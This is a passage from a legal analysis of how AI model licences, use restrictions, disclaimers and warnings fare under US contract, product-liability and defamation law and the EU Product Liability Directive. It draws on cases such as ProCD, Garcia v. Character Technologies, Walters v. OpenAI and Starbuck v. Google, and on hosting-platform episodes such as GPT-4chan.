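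Courts disagree about how far licences and platform terms are binding. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory sold on disc, even though it assumed that copyright didn't cover the listings. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions and showing them in search results. The court held that this was in substance a copyright claim.

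The two halves of the invented caveat could fare differently under these rulings. "Research only" resembles the directory's ban on commercial use, which a court in Chicago enforced but one in New York might not. "Not for medical use" is more likely to be enforced in both places. Henderson and Lemley suggest that a court could see a ban on unauthorised professional advice as protecting public safety, which is not the purpose of copyright. They are less confident about the future, because safety rules could also be at risk if other courts adopt the reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). In that case, a federal judge in California refused to let the social network X use its standard terms to stop a company from copying public posts, because this would set up a private copyright system.

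Suppose the developer of the symptom-checker's model had made the firm click "I agree", and a court upheld the ban on medical use. The developer would then have to show what it had lost through the breach. The developer gave the model away, so it lost no sale. Contract damages compensate the party to whom the promise was made, so the patient's injury would count as the developer's loss only if the patient made the developer pay for it.

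A patient usually cannot enforce a model licence. Outsiders can generally enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them a right under it, and model licences are not normally written to give patients such a right.

The contract also does not bind later recipients of the weights who have not agreed to it. If the firm passes a copy to a second company that agrees to nothing, the developer may have a claim against the firm for failing to pass on the terms, but probably none against the second company. Many builders will be in the second company's position, since hardly any applications keep the AI licence of the model they use. The developer could enforce a property right against them, so much depends on whether one exists.

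### When the policy and the licence disagree

Alibaba's Qwen models show how a developer can undercut its own caveat. Most of them carry the Apache 2.0 licence, while a usage policy on Alibaba's website sets limits on what people may do. Section 2 of Apache grants everyone an irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the work. Section 4 lists what a person who redistributes it must do, such as including the licence and marking changed files, and none of these duties limits what anyone uses the work for. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence leaves no room for the policy and often overrides it. (They also cite section 9 as making acceptance unnecessary, but that section is about warranties offered by redistributors.)

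A builder who gets Qwen from Hugging Face isn't told of the policy or asked to accept it, and can point to a licence from Alibaba that permits the use. Alibaba could in principle have required people to accept the policy before downloading, because someone can have permission to do a thing and separately promise not to do it. It would then have a contract with them alongside the licence, and a court would have to decide how the two fitted together.

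Meta avoids this by making its acceptable use policy part of the Llama licence. Chae and colleagues want other developers to do something similar. Their draft revision of Apache attaches a policy, replaces the copyright notice with a model card, and extends the licence beyond copyright to other intellectual property and relevant rights. The wider wording would help if a court recognised a right in weights other than copyright, but it can't create such a right.

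A developer who adds use restrictions can no longer call the model "open source" as the Open Source Initiative defines it, because that definition forbids licences that discriminate against a field of endeavour, such as medicine. The choice of licence is therefore partly about reputation and convenience, since companies know how to handle Apache but must have a lawyer read anything unfamiliar. Developers also need legal help to write such terms. One of the four developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed about choosing a behavioural-use licence said licensing was "not our expertise".

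No replacement has become standard. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes the latest attempt, the OpenMDW 1.1 licence, which the Linux Foundation released on 28 May 2026. A licence designed for models can make clear which files it covers, but it doesn't resolve whether weights are property.

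### Disclaimers between companies

Liability disclaimers are more likely to work than use restrictions. The MIT licence supplies software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability for damages. Sections 7 and 8 of the Apache licence do much the same, and make users solely responsible for deciding whether the work suits their purpose.

Nearly every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods. Under Article 2, a merchant who sells goods makes certain implied promises, including that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Section 2-316 lets the seller exclude these promises, normally with words such as "as is". Without such words, a written exclusion of the promise of ordinary fitness must mention "merchantability" and be conspicuous, which is why so many disclaimers are in capitals. Courts have often applied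 Article 2 to purchased software, but it fits a free download of model weights less well because there may be no sale and the weights may not be goods.

Under Section 2-316, a seller's specific claim also prevails over a general disclaimer if the two can't reasonably be read as consistent. Suppose a developer charges for a model and states in its card that the model detects 95% of urgent cases. If it detects only half, an "as is" disclaimer might not protect the developer. This gives developers a reason to publish vague caveats instead of the precise figures builders need.

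Section 2-719 lets the parties limit what a seller must pay for a defect, for example to a refund, and exclude losses that follow from it, such as lost profits. A court will not enforce the exclusion if it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The law presumes unfairness when consumer goods injure a person, but not when the loss is commercial. A symptom-checker firm that lost customers because of a bad model would therefore struggle to have the exclusion set aside. An injured patient's claim falls mainly under negligence and product liability law.

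Disclaimers, which protect the developer, also depend less on agreement than use restrictions do. The developer needs an agreement to enforce a restriction meant to protect other people, such as "not for medical use". But it can often resist the firm's claim for bad performance whether or not the firm accepted the licence, because either the disclaimer applies or the developer never promised anything. If the firm argues that it never accepted the licence, it casts doubt on the contract from which it would derive a warranty.

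A disclaimer is hard to call conspicuous when the licence text is missing from the model's folder, as it was for most of the permissively labelled models that Jewitt and colleagues checked. Disclaimers also generally offer little protection against claims of deliberate wrongdoing, and the Apache licence makes an exception for liability that the law requires, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts.

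An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and it can shift the cost of harm in either direction between a model's provider and its users. Companies that sell access to closed models often promise to cover customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, usually only if the customer kept the built-in filters on. Reed Smith, a law firm, contrasts this with the MIT and Apache licences and the modified MIT licence of the Chinese model Kimi, which typically disclaim all responsibility. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that companies running their own open-weight models may also have no indemnity for inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs.

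Some licences, including Meta's for Llama, reverse the promise by requiring users to cover the developer against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If the patient sued the developer of a model with such a licence, the developer could require the symptom-checker firm to cover the claim. This is the clearest way a licence shifts responsibility from one company to another, but it works only if the firm can pay.

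Hosted services put similar risks on their users. Lilian Edwards and colleagues studied the terms of a sample of generative AI providers in early 2023, focusing mainly on copyright and personal data, and found that providers tended to leave users with the legal risk of outputs. They describe a "platformisation paradigm" in which providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, even though their own models generate the content. Google's terms for its open-weight Gemma models, as quoted by Henderson and Lemley, likewise make users "solely responsible for Outputs and their subsequent uses".

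A large customer, such as a hospital group paying for a custom model, could negotiate for a warranty of the model's accuracy, an indemnity and a right to inspect test results. Someone who downloads weights for free has nobody to negotiate with, and can only weigh the saving in fees against the cost of testing and insurance.

### What hosting platforms can do

A platform can stop hosting a model it doesn't own and close an account without winning a lawsuit. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face learned this in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face for anyone to download.

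Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers and switched off the features that let people try or deploy it with a click. Staff later decided that disclaimers weren't enough and blocked access altogether.

EleutherAI's model card for GPT-J warned against using the model to interact with people, which Kilcher did with GPT-4chan, his fine-tuned version. But EleutherAI had released GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, which did not make that warning binding. Hugging Face could still act against GPT-4chan because it controlled the model's page. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale acknowledge that researchers could use the same model to study how to detect hate speech. They found that platforms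 lacked clear legal guidance and were making up rules as problems arose.

Hugging Face also lets developers restrict, or "gate", a download. Users must log in and share their contact details, and the developer can approve requests automatically or review each one. Gating turns a caveat into a clickwrap agreement and records who accepted it. With manual approval, the developer can ask how applicants plan to use the model. But applicants can lie, and a single approved user can publish an ungated copy.

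In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies were soon circulating publicly. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that encourages platforms to remove material when a copyright owner complains. Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices. If a user objects to a notice, the platform can restore the material unless the complainant goes to court, which a developer whose copyright is doubtful may not want to do.

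Payment companies can force platforms to make changes that no model developer asked for. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, long allowed users to upload models trained to reproduce the faces of real people, although the licences of the underlying image generators already prohibited many of the abusive uses. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving it because of explicit content. That month Civitai banned models of real people, telling users that payment companies required this before they would discuss working with it.

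The change was quick and broad, affecting harmless uploads as well as abusive ones. But in July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that people had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. A payment company can make a site choose between hosting a kind of content and keeping its income, but it has no such power over someone who shares files for free.

### Once copies are out

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer who had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term, despite clear evidence of misuse. In 2026, Chae and colleagues cite no such lawsuit over an open-weight model either. Some disputes may have ended with a threatening letter or a private settlement, which leaves no public record. But there is no known judgment from which a builder could learn what happens to someone who breaks a use restriction.

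Cost can't fully explain this, because some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers may fear the consequences of a lawsuit whether they win or lose. AI companies collect training data from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so a developer who persuaded a court to enforce its own standard terms would strengthen the argument of every website that wants to sue it. If the developer lost, other builders would learn that they could ignore the restriction.

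Other laws give developers little help in enforcing caveats. The main US anti-hacking law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but publishing a model's weights opens all of it. The Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's safety training doesn't breach the DMCA's rules against breaking digital locks.

A developer can still ask platforms to remove copies, refuse the offender access to later versions, and publicly disown the use. Microsoft withdrew its own copy of VibeVoice, but other people kept sharing the code. California's AI Transparency Act relies on developers having more power than this. It requires certain developers to make licensees keep a feature that marks content as AI-generated, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The developer of a hosted model can back up a revocation by cutting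 off access, but for downloaded weights revocation is only an instruction to stop, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce it.

They conclude that legislatures should ban harmful uses directly, since companies write terms in their own interest and may enforce a ban on competitors before a ban on abuse. They add that a blanket ban on medical diagnosis could do harm if it became widespread. McDuff and colleagues defend licences because legislation is slow and general. A developer who knows that a translation model makes many errors can prohibit its use on medical documents on the day of release, while a law would have to cover every translation model. Both arguments can be right, but the case for licences depends on builders obeying terms that nobody has enforced.

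Some users will follow licence restrictions that may be unenforceable. A company with investors and a legal department may comply with a ban just to avoid an expensive dispute over whether it is valid, and people often feel bound by contracts that a court wouldn't uphold. The same caution can stop useful work. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid circumventing its safety measures and make no exception for researchers who want to test them, so a careful university might decide against testing the model while someone with worse motives removes its refusals.

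Technical measures could prevent some uses that the terms alone can't, but developers haven't always used them. Henderson and Lemley found that models whose terms restricted professional advice did not refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models, and a model that never discussed health would be much less useful. Still, if a developer forbids a use in its terms but releases a model that readily allows it, the developer will find it harder to argue that it had no other way to prevent the harm.

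## Warnings, misuse and disclaimers in United States liability law

A developer that can't enforce a caveat against a builder may still want to use it as a defence when somebody gets hurt. The patient in the symptom-checker case never agreed to the model's licence and would sue in tort, the area of law that covers injuries whether or not the parties have a contract. Each American state makes its own tort law. Judges often look to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of product liability rules, but a rule in it isn't binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it.

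In a liability case, a caveat can be a warning, which tells people about a danger so that they can avoid it. It can also be evidence that the harmful use was misuse, or a disclaimer, which tries to rule out the claim however dangerous the product was. A line such as "not for medical use, no liability accepted" is all three at once, and courts apply a different rule to each.

### When a model counts as a product

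The patient could sue the developer for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The patient could instead bring a product liability claim, which focuses on the product's condition, but would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. The Restatement defines products as tangible goods distributed commercially, along with other things, such as electricity, that reach people in a similar enough way.

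Courts hesitate to extend product liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be one. A symptom checker resembles both the encyclopedia and the software.

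The leading ruling on whether an AI app is a product under liability law is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only whether they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

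Under the same approach, the patient's lawyer would call this a design failure, because the app had no step that sent people with chest pain to an emergency service. The defendants would reply that the harm came from a sentence advising rest, which is more like the text of the encyclopedia.

A developer that gives a model away may still be subject to product liability. Section 20 of the Restatement covers companies that provide products free to promote other commercial activity, which could include a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service. It probably wouldn't cover a university laboratory that shares a model with other researchers, so an injured patient would have to prove the laboratory was negligent.

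### A caveat as a warning

Section 2 of the Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. According to a course outline from NYU Law (2014), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The test for inadequate warnings is almost the same, but it considers reasonable instructions or warnings instead of an alternative design.

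A clear caveat may therefore defeat a claim about warnings but leave a claim about design intact. *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes comment l to section 2, which requires a seller to design a risk out of a product if the seller can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of that risk in place. When no such design is available, a warning is normally enough. The previous Restatement was more favorable to sellers, who could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product was not considered defective if it was safe for anyone who did.

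FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a case in which a prominent warning did not protect a tyre manufacturer from a claim about its design. A man mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim although he had seen the warning against it, which included a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. He argued that the manufacturer should have adopted a safer design that its competitors already used, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict in his favour. A California appeal court reasoned similarly in 1997, in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi. It treated an adequate warning as a complete defence to a failure-to-warn claim but only "one factor to be weighed" in a design claim.

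The patient would need to identify an alternative design for the model. Training it to refuse every medical question would be a weak choice because it would make the model much less useful. Training it to recommend emergency care whenever someone describes chest pain would take almost nothing away from users. Causation would be harder to prove, because the firm fine-tuned the model and might have erased that behaviour. Experts could test this by training a comparable model to recommend emergency care for chest pain, fine-tuning it on the firm's data, and then asking it about chest pain.

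Evidence about competitors would help too, as it did in the tyre case. Koenecke and colleagues found that rival services transcribed Whisper's problem recordings without comparable made-up text, which is the sort of evidence a claimant would need in a case about an AI scribe.

States disagree on whether a claimant must prove that a safer alternative design existed. *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the drafting of the rules, calls this requirement controversial, though it finds that the overwhelming majority of courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998) reports that a claimant in Minnesota can establish a basic case without proving that a feasible alternative existed.

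Claims about inadequate warnings can also fail on causation. The *Garcia* judge noted that, in Florida, a person who didn't read a product's warning can't claim that a better one would have prevented the injury. A developer could use this against a firm that built on its model without opening the model card, arguing that adding an error rate to the card would have changed nothing. But a developer who argues this can hardly also claim that its caveat put the firm on notice.

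Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted the Restatement's product liability rules, call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress". Decades ago they complained that plaintiffs could get a failure-to-warn claim to a jury with little more than rhetoric. After an accident, it is always easy to say that one more sentence of warning would have prevented it, and model cards have no length limit that would rule out adding one.

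### Relying on the builder to pass the warning on

The developer warned the firm, which didn't warn the patient. A supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable intermediary to warn users. Drug companies, for example, generally warn doctors instead of patients. The wider doctrine grew out of section 388 of the first Restatement, which dealt with negligent suppliers of dangerous goods and which the law firm Hanson Bridgett dates to 1934.

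The modern Restatement has no fixed rule on intermediaries. A court considers how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could feasibly reach the user directly. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court also required the supplier to have actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary to convey the warning.

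The developer in the invented case would have trouble with this. A firm that sells a medical app has a strong commercial reason not to tell patients that its model is "not for medical use". The developer had also never heard of the firm, so it would struggle to show that it relied on the firm. Its position would be better if the firm had supplied a hospital, where doctors could judge the advice before it reached a patient.

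A model developer can warn end users directly more easily than most component suppliers can. It can train the model to tell users to see a doctor, whereas a steel supplier can't label every car door. The firm deploying the model could remove that training, but the developer would then have a much stronger claim that it did what it could to warn users.

### When a model is only a component

Section 5 of the Restatement is probably upstream developers' best defence. In the text published by The Florida Bar, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if the component is "defective in itself" and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Otherwise the maker of the finished product is responsible.

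The rule exists because a supplier of a material with a thousand uses would otherwise have to study a thousand products to warn about each one, and might stop selling to anyone whose product looked risky. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), and Texas has also adopted it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit describes a Texas case over deaths involving a portable generator, in which the trial court found that the company that made only the engine had no duty to warn the generator's users.

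The closest precedent for a "not for medical use" caveat is *In re TMJ Implants* (1996). DuPont supplied Teflon to a small company called Vitek, which made it into jaw implants that broke down inside patients. DuPont had told Vitek that it made the material for industrial purposes and did not test it for medical ones. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which could still pay damages. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, as other courts had done, because Teflon was safe in many other products and Vitek had designed the implant.

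The developer of the model used in the symptom checker would cite DuPont's success, and the cases look alike if only the caveats are compared. But Teflon had no medical function until Vitek gave it one, whereas a general-purpose language model can answer medical questions as soon as someone downloads it. If the model already told people with chest pain to rest before the firm fine-tuned it, the patient could argue that the model itself was a defective component. The developer would answer that a model can be fit for drafting letters and summarising reports but not for triage, and that being unsuitable for one job is not a defect. No court has yet decided between these arguments for an open-weight model.

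In *Garcia*, the component rule kept Google in the case. The founders of Character Technologies had previously worked on language models at Google. The judge held that if Garcia meant only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public, she hadn't shown that Google supplied a component. But she also alleged that Google had initially built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, and provided computing services without which the app couldn't have existed. These allegations were enough for the claim to continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson's response that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Because the case settled, a trial won't resolve this dispute.

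The remark about public technology is of limited help to developers of open-weight models, because publishing weights supplies the part itself, not just research on how to build it. The second half of section 5 helps them more, since a developer that posts a file and never speaks to the firm using it has not participated in designing the firm's product. A developer that sends engineers to help a customer adapt its model for patients is more exposed to liability, even if those engineers make the product safer. This discourages developers from helping, although the effect is weaker because, under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice doesn't by itself amount to substantial participation.

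### A caveat as evidence of misuse

Early product liability law gave makers a simple defence when a product was misused. According to In Compliance, a magazine for product engineers, the California Supreme Court's founding decision of 1963 covered products that were unsafe for their "intended use". If that were still the test, a developer could avoid liability by listing a few harmless intended uses in its model card.

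Courts now generally ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Under the Restatement, a designer must consider foreseeable misuse and modification, but need not guard against conduct that is too unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid. Asking a chatbot about chest pain is not unreasonable, unusual or costly to avoid. A developer can also foresee that a firm might build a medical product on a general-purpose model, especially if the developer wrote "not for medical use".

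Misuse can still reduce what a developer pays. Most states let a jury divide responsibility by percentage, and a jury could put most of it on a firm that read the caveat and went ahead. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient, who did nothing wrong, might then collect 20% of the damages from the developer and nothing from the firm if it has closed. The caveat would have moved part of the loss to the patient.

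In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. It cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, forbid anyone to bypass its safety measures, and state that people use the service at their own risk.

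The terms could help OpenAI argue that Adam's own conduct contributed to his death, though a jury may expect less care from a 16-year-old than from an adult. They are weaker evidence that the conduct was unforeseeable, since a company has no need to forbid conduct it doesn't expect. The family also argues that OpenAI could have done more to prevent the harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

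These are arguments in court filings, and no judge has accepted or rejected them. The Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined *Raine* with similar suits and paused them until a trial judge was in place. The combined proceeding covers cases from several counties and will take place in San Francisco, according to the *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that families were still pursuing their claims there on 1 December 2026.

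A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in California in October 2026 by the parents of a woman with epilepsy is even closer to the symptom checker example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, and so effectively practised medicine without a licence. OpenAI both built the model and ran the service, so a ruling would not settle how a court would treat a developer whose model reached the patient through another company's app.

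### A caveat as a disclaimer

Pure disclaimers protect sellers the least. Under section 18 of the Restatement, disclaimers, waivers and similar contract terms do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for injury to a person by a new product. The rule applies even to buyers who signed a waiver, on the reasoning that ordinary consumers lack the information and bargaining power to give up such rights fairly. It does not stop two companies from agreeing how to divide a purely commercial loss.

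The upstream developer's "as is" clause would therefore not protect it against the patient's product liability claim. Making patients click a box to accept that the app "is not medical advice" would not protect the firm either. Those words might still count as a warning, and a jury could consider whether they were prominent and whether the app contradicted them by answering questions about symptoms.

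Section 18 covers only product liability, so a defendant has a reason to argue that its app is a service. Some states enforce clear waivers of negligence, typically for risky recreation such as skydiving, but medical care is different. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital made a patient sign on admission, because the hospital provided an essential service and the patient had no real choice. A court could extend this reasoning to a symptom checker, though someone choosing among dozens of apps has more choice than someone arriving at a hospital.

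A disclaimer also offers no protection against a government that never agreed to it. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, accusing it of various illegal practices (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court has yet ruled on whether the accusations are true.

### Warnings about false statements

Caveats have worked most clearly in a defamation case. Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, and whether a statement is defamatory depends on how a reader would understand it. A warning to the reader can therefore defeat a claim by someone who never saw the warning.

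*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes extensively from the ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told the journalist Frederick Riehl that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. He had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, knew it had invented things before, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so again.

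In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. It also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent merely for releasing a model it knew would make errors, because that standard would make the company liable however careful it had been. The court treated OpenAI's work on reducing errors and its warnings to users as evidence that it had not acted with "actual malice", which a public figure suing for defamation has to prove. Actual malice means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

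The ruling is a weaker precedent for caveats than it looks. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the court gave three independent reasons, one of which was that Walters could not recover damages. He had admitted that he suffered no loss, so his claim would have failed even without the warnings. Goldman points out that this type of lawsuit is pointless if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. But Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, and the decision of one Georgia trial court doesn't bind other judges.

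A Delaware judge declined to follow it in July 2026. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued Google in October 2025. His complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) lists 22 statements by Google's AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record, and calls them "radioactive lies". Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person would rely on the output.

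In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to rule for Google on the basis of its warnings. Judge Meghan Adams had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. In *Walters*, both sides had gathered evidence on these points before the court ruled. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.

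Unlike Walters, Starbuck also says he sent Google's lawyers two notices before the statements in his complaint appeared, and that Google did nothing. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may be a poor answer to someone who has reported a particular mistake. But Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and some of them are weak. For example, his claim that Google deliberately built the system to harm him rests on an answer from the chatbot itself. The ruling lets the case proceed and leaves the effect of the warnings to be decided later.

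Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta over its chatbot's false statements. He and Meta had settled in August 2025, so the court never ruled on whether Meta's warnings would have protected the company.

### Gemma and the limits of "not intended for this"

Starbuck's complaint also covers Google's Gemma models. Shortly after he sued, US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her and fake links to news articles to support it. After her letter, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, where people could try the model without downloading it. The company said it had seen non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there and had never intended the model as a consumer tool.

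That explanation is a caveat about intended use, given after the harm. It is somewhat persuasive because AI Studio is a site for developers, but Google had put the model behind a text box where a visitor could ask it anything. By removing the model from the site, Google showed that it could do more to limit this use than state its intentions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface.

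When someone downloads Gemma and builds a chatbot with it, the *Walters* defence depends on what the chatbot's readers see. The model card's warning about inaccurate output doesn't affect how they understand a false accusation if the builder leaves the warning out of the app. The upstream developer's protection could therefore depend on a notice that only the builder can display.

### How a caveat can hurt its author

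Foreseeability is part of the tests for defective design and inadequate warning, and in many states it helps decide whether a defendant had a duty of care at all. A caveat such as "Not for medical use" is good evidence that the developer foresaw medical use. OpenAI's admission in Whisper's model card that nobody can restrict a released model to its intended uses is stronger evidence, because it shows that OpenAI foresaw misuse and knew a caveat might not prevent it.

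*Garcia* shows how a court can use such material. Google employees had researched the dangers of language models and raised the concern that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to the text. The judge held that these and other allegations about Google's internal knowledge could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted the company required actual knowledge, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

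A precise caveat is stronger evidence than a vague one. The developer could use the invented warning about a 9% error rate on chest pain in a dispute with the firm, but a patient could also use it against the developer to show that the developer had measured the danger before release. A warning that the model "may produce inaccurate output" would be much less useful to the patient.

Evidence law does little to correct this. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, partly so that companies won't be afraid to make them. The rule doesn't cover a model card that the developer published before the accident.

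A developer that stays silent about a risk can still be liable, however, because it is responsible for risks it should have foreseen as well as those it wrote down. Any competent developer knows that people ask language models about their health, so admitting such an obvious risk adds little to its liability. Developers have the most reason not to disclose dangers that only their own tests would reveal, which are also the ones builders are least able to discover.

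A suit filed on 12 November 2026 goes much further in using companies' own words against them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits are asking a San Francisco court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The complaint cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported that month. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and is so far only a complaint. General warnings about AI would be weak evidence in an injury case, where the claimant must connect a particular defect to a particular harm.

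### What legislators propose

Two bills in the US Senate would change how much legal protection a caveat gives developers, in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how it wants the model to behave, document the model's known failures and suitable uses, and keep all this up to date. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, committed fraud or engaged in deliberate misconduct.

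The bill addresses the problem of the 9% warning because it would protect a developer that publishes the figure. The burden would fall on professionals and their clients. A doctor could know that a model misses one urgent case in eleven but be unable to tell which ones, and an injured patient could no longer sue the company best placed to fix the model. The bill would not protect the symptom-checker developer, because patients use the app without a professional.

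The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from them. It would void some contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Caveats about use would still matter, because a deployer that substantially modified a system, or deliberately misused it contrary to its intended use, could be liable as if it were the developer. The symptom-checker firm did both, so the bill would probably strengthen the claim against it. The bill would probably also make it harder for the upstream developer to rely on a liability disclaimer.

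Both bills went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and each will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a case on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the symptom-checker case, neither company could blame the model as though it were a separate wrongdoer. The law expressly allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could still cite its caveat and blame the firm, and the patient could use the same caveat to show that the developer foresaw the danger.

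## European product liability and consumer law

In the European Union (EU), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly includes software as a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer. The patient in the symptom-checker case would therefore not have to persuade a judge there that software can be a product. A manufacturer must compensate people its defective product injures, even if it took all reasonable care.

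The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will owe compensation for injuries but not for purely financial losses, so contract law and other national rules still govern disclaimers about those losses.

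### Whether bad advice comes from a product

The Directive covers AI systems whether people download them or use them online, but it doesn't mention model weights. A developer could argue that weights, as a file of numbers, resemble the "mere source code" excluded in one of the recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that guide courts but aren't binding. This argument looks weak once a firm has built the weights into an app, because a component can be any tangible or intangible item.

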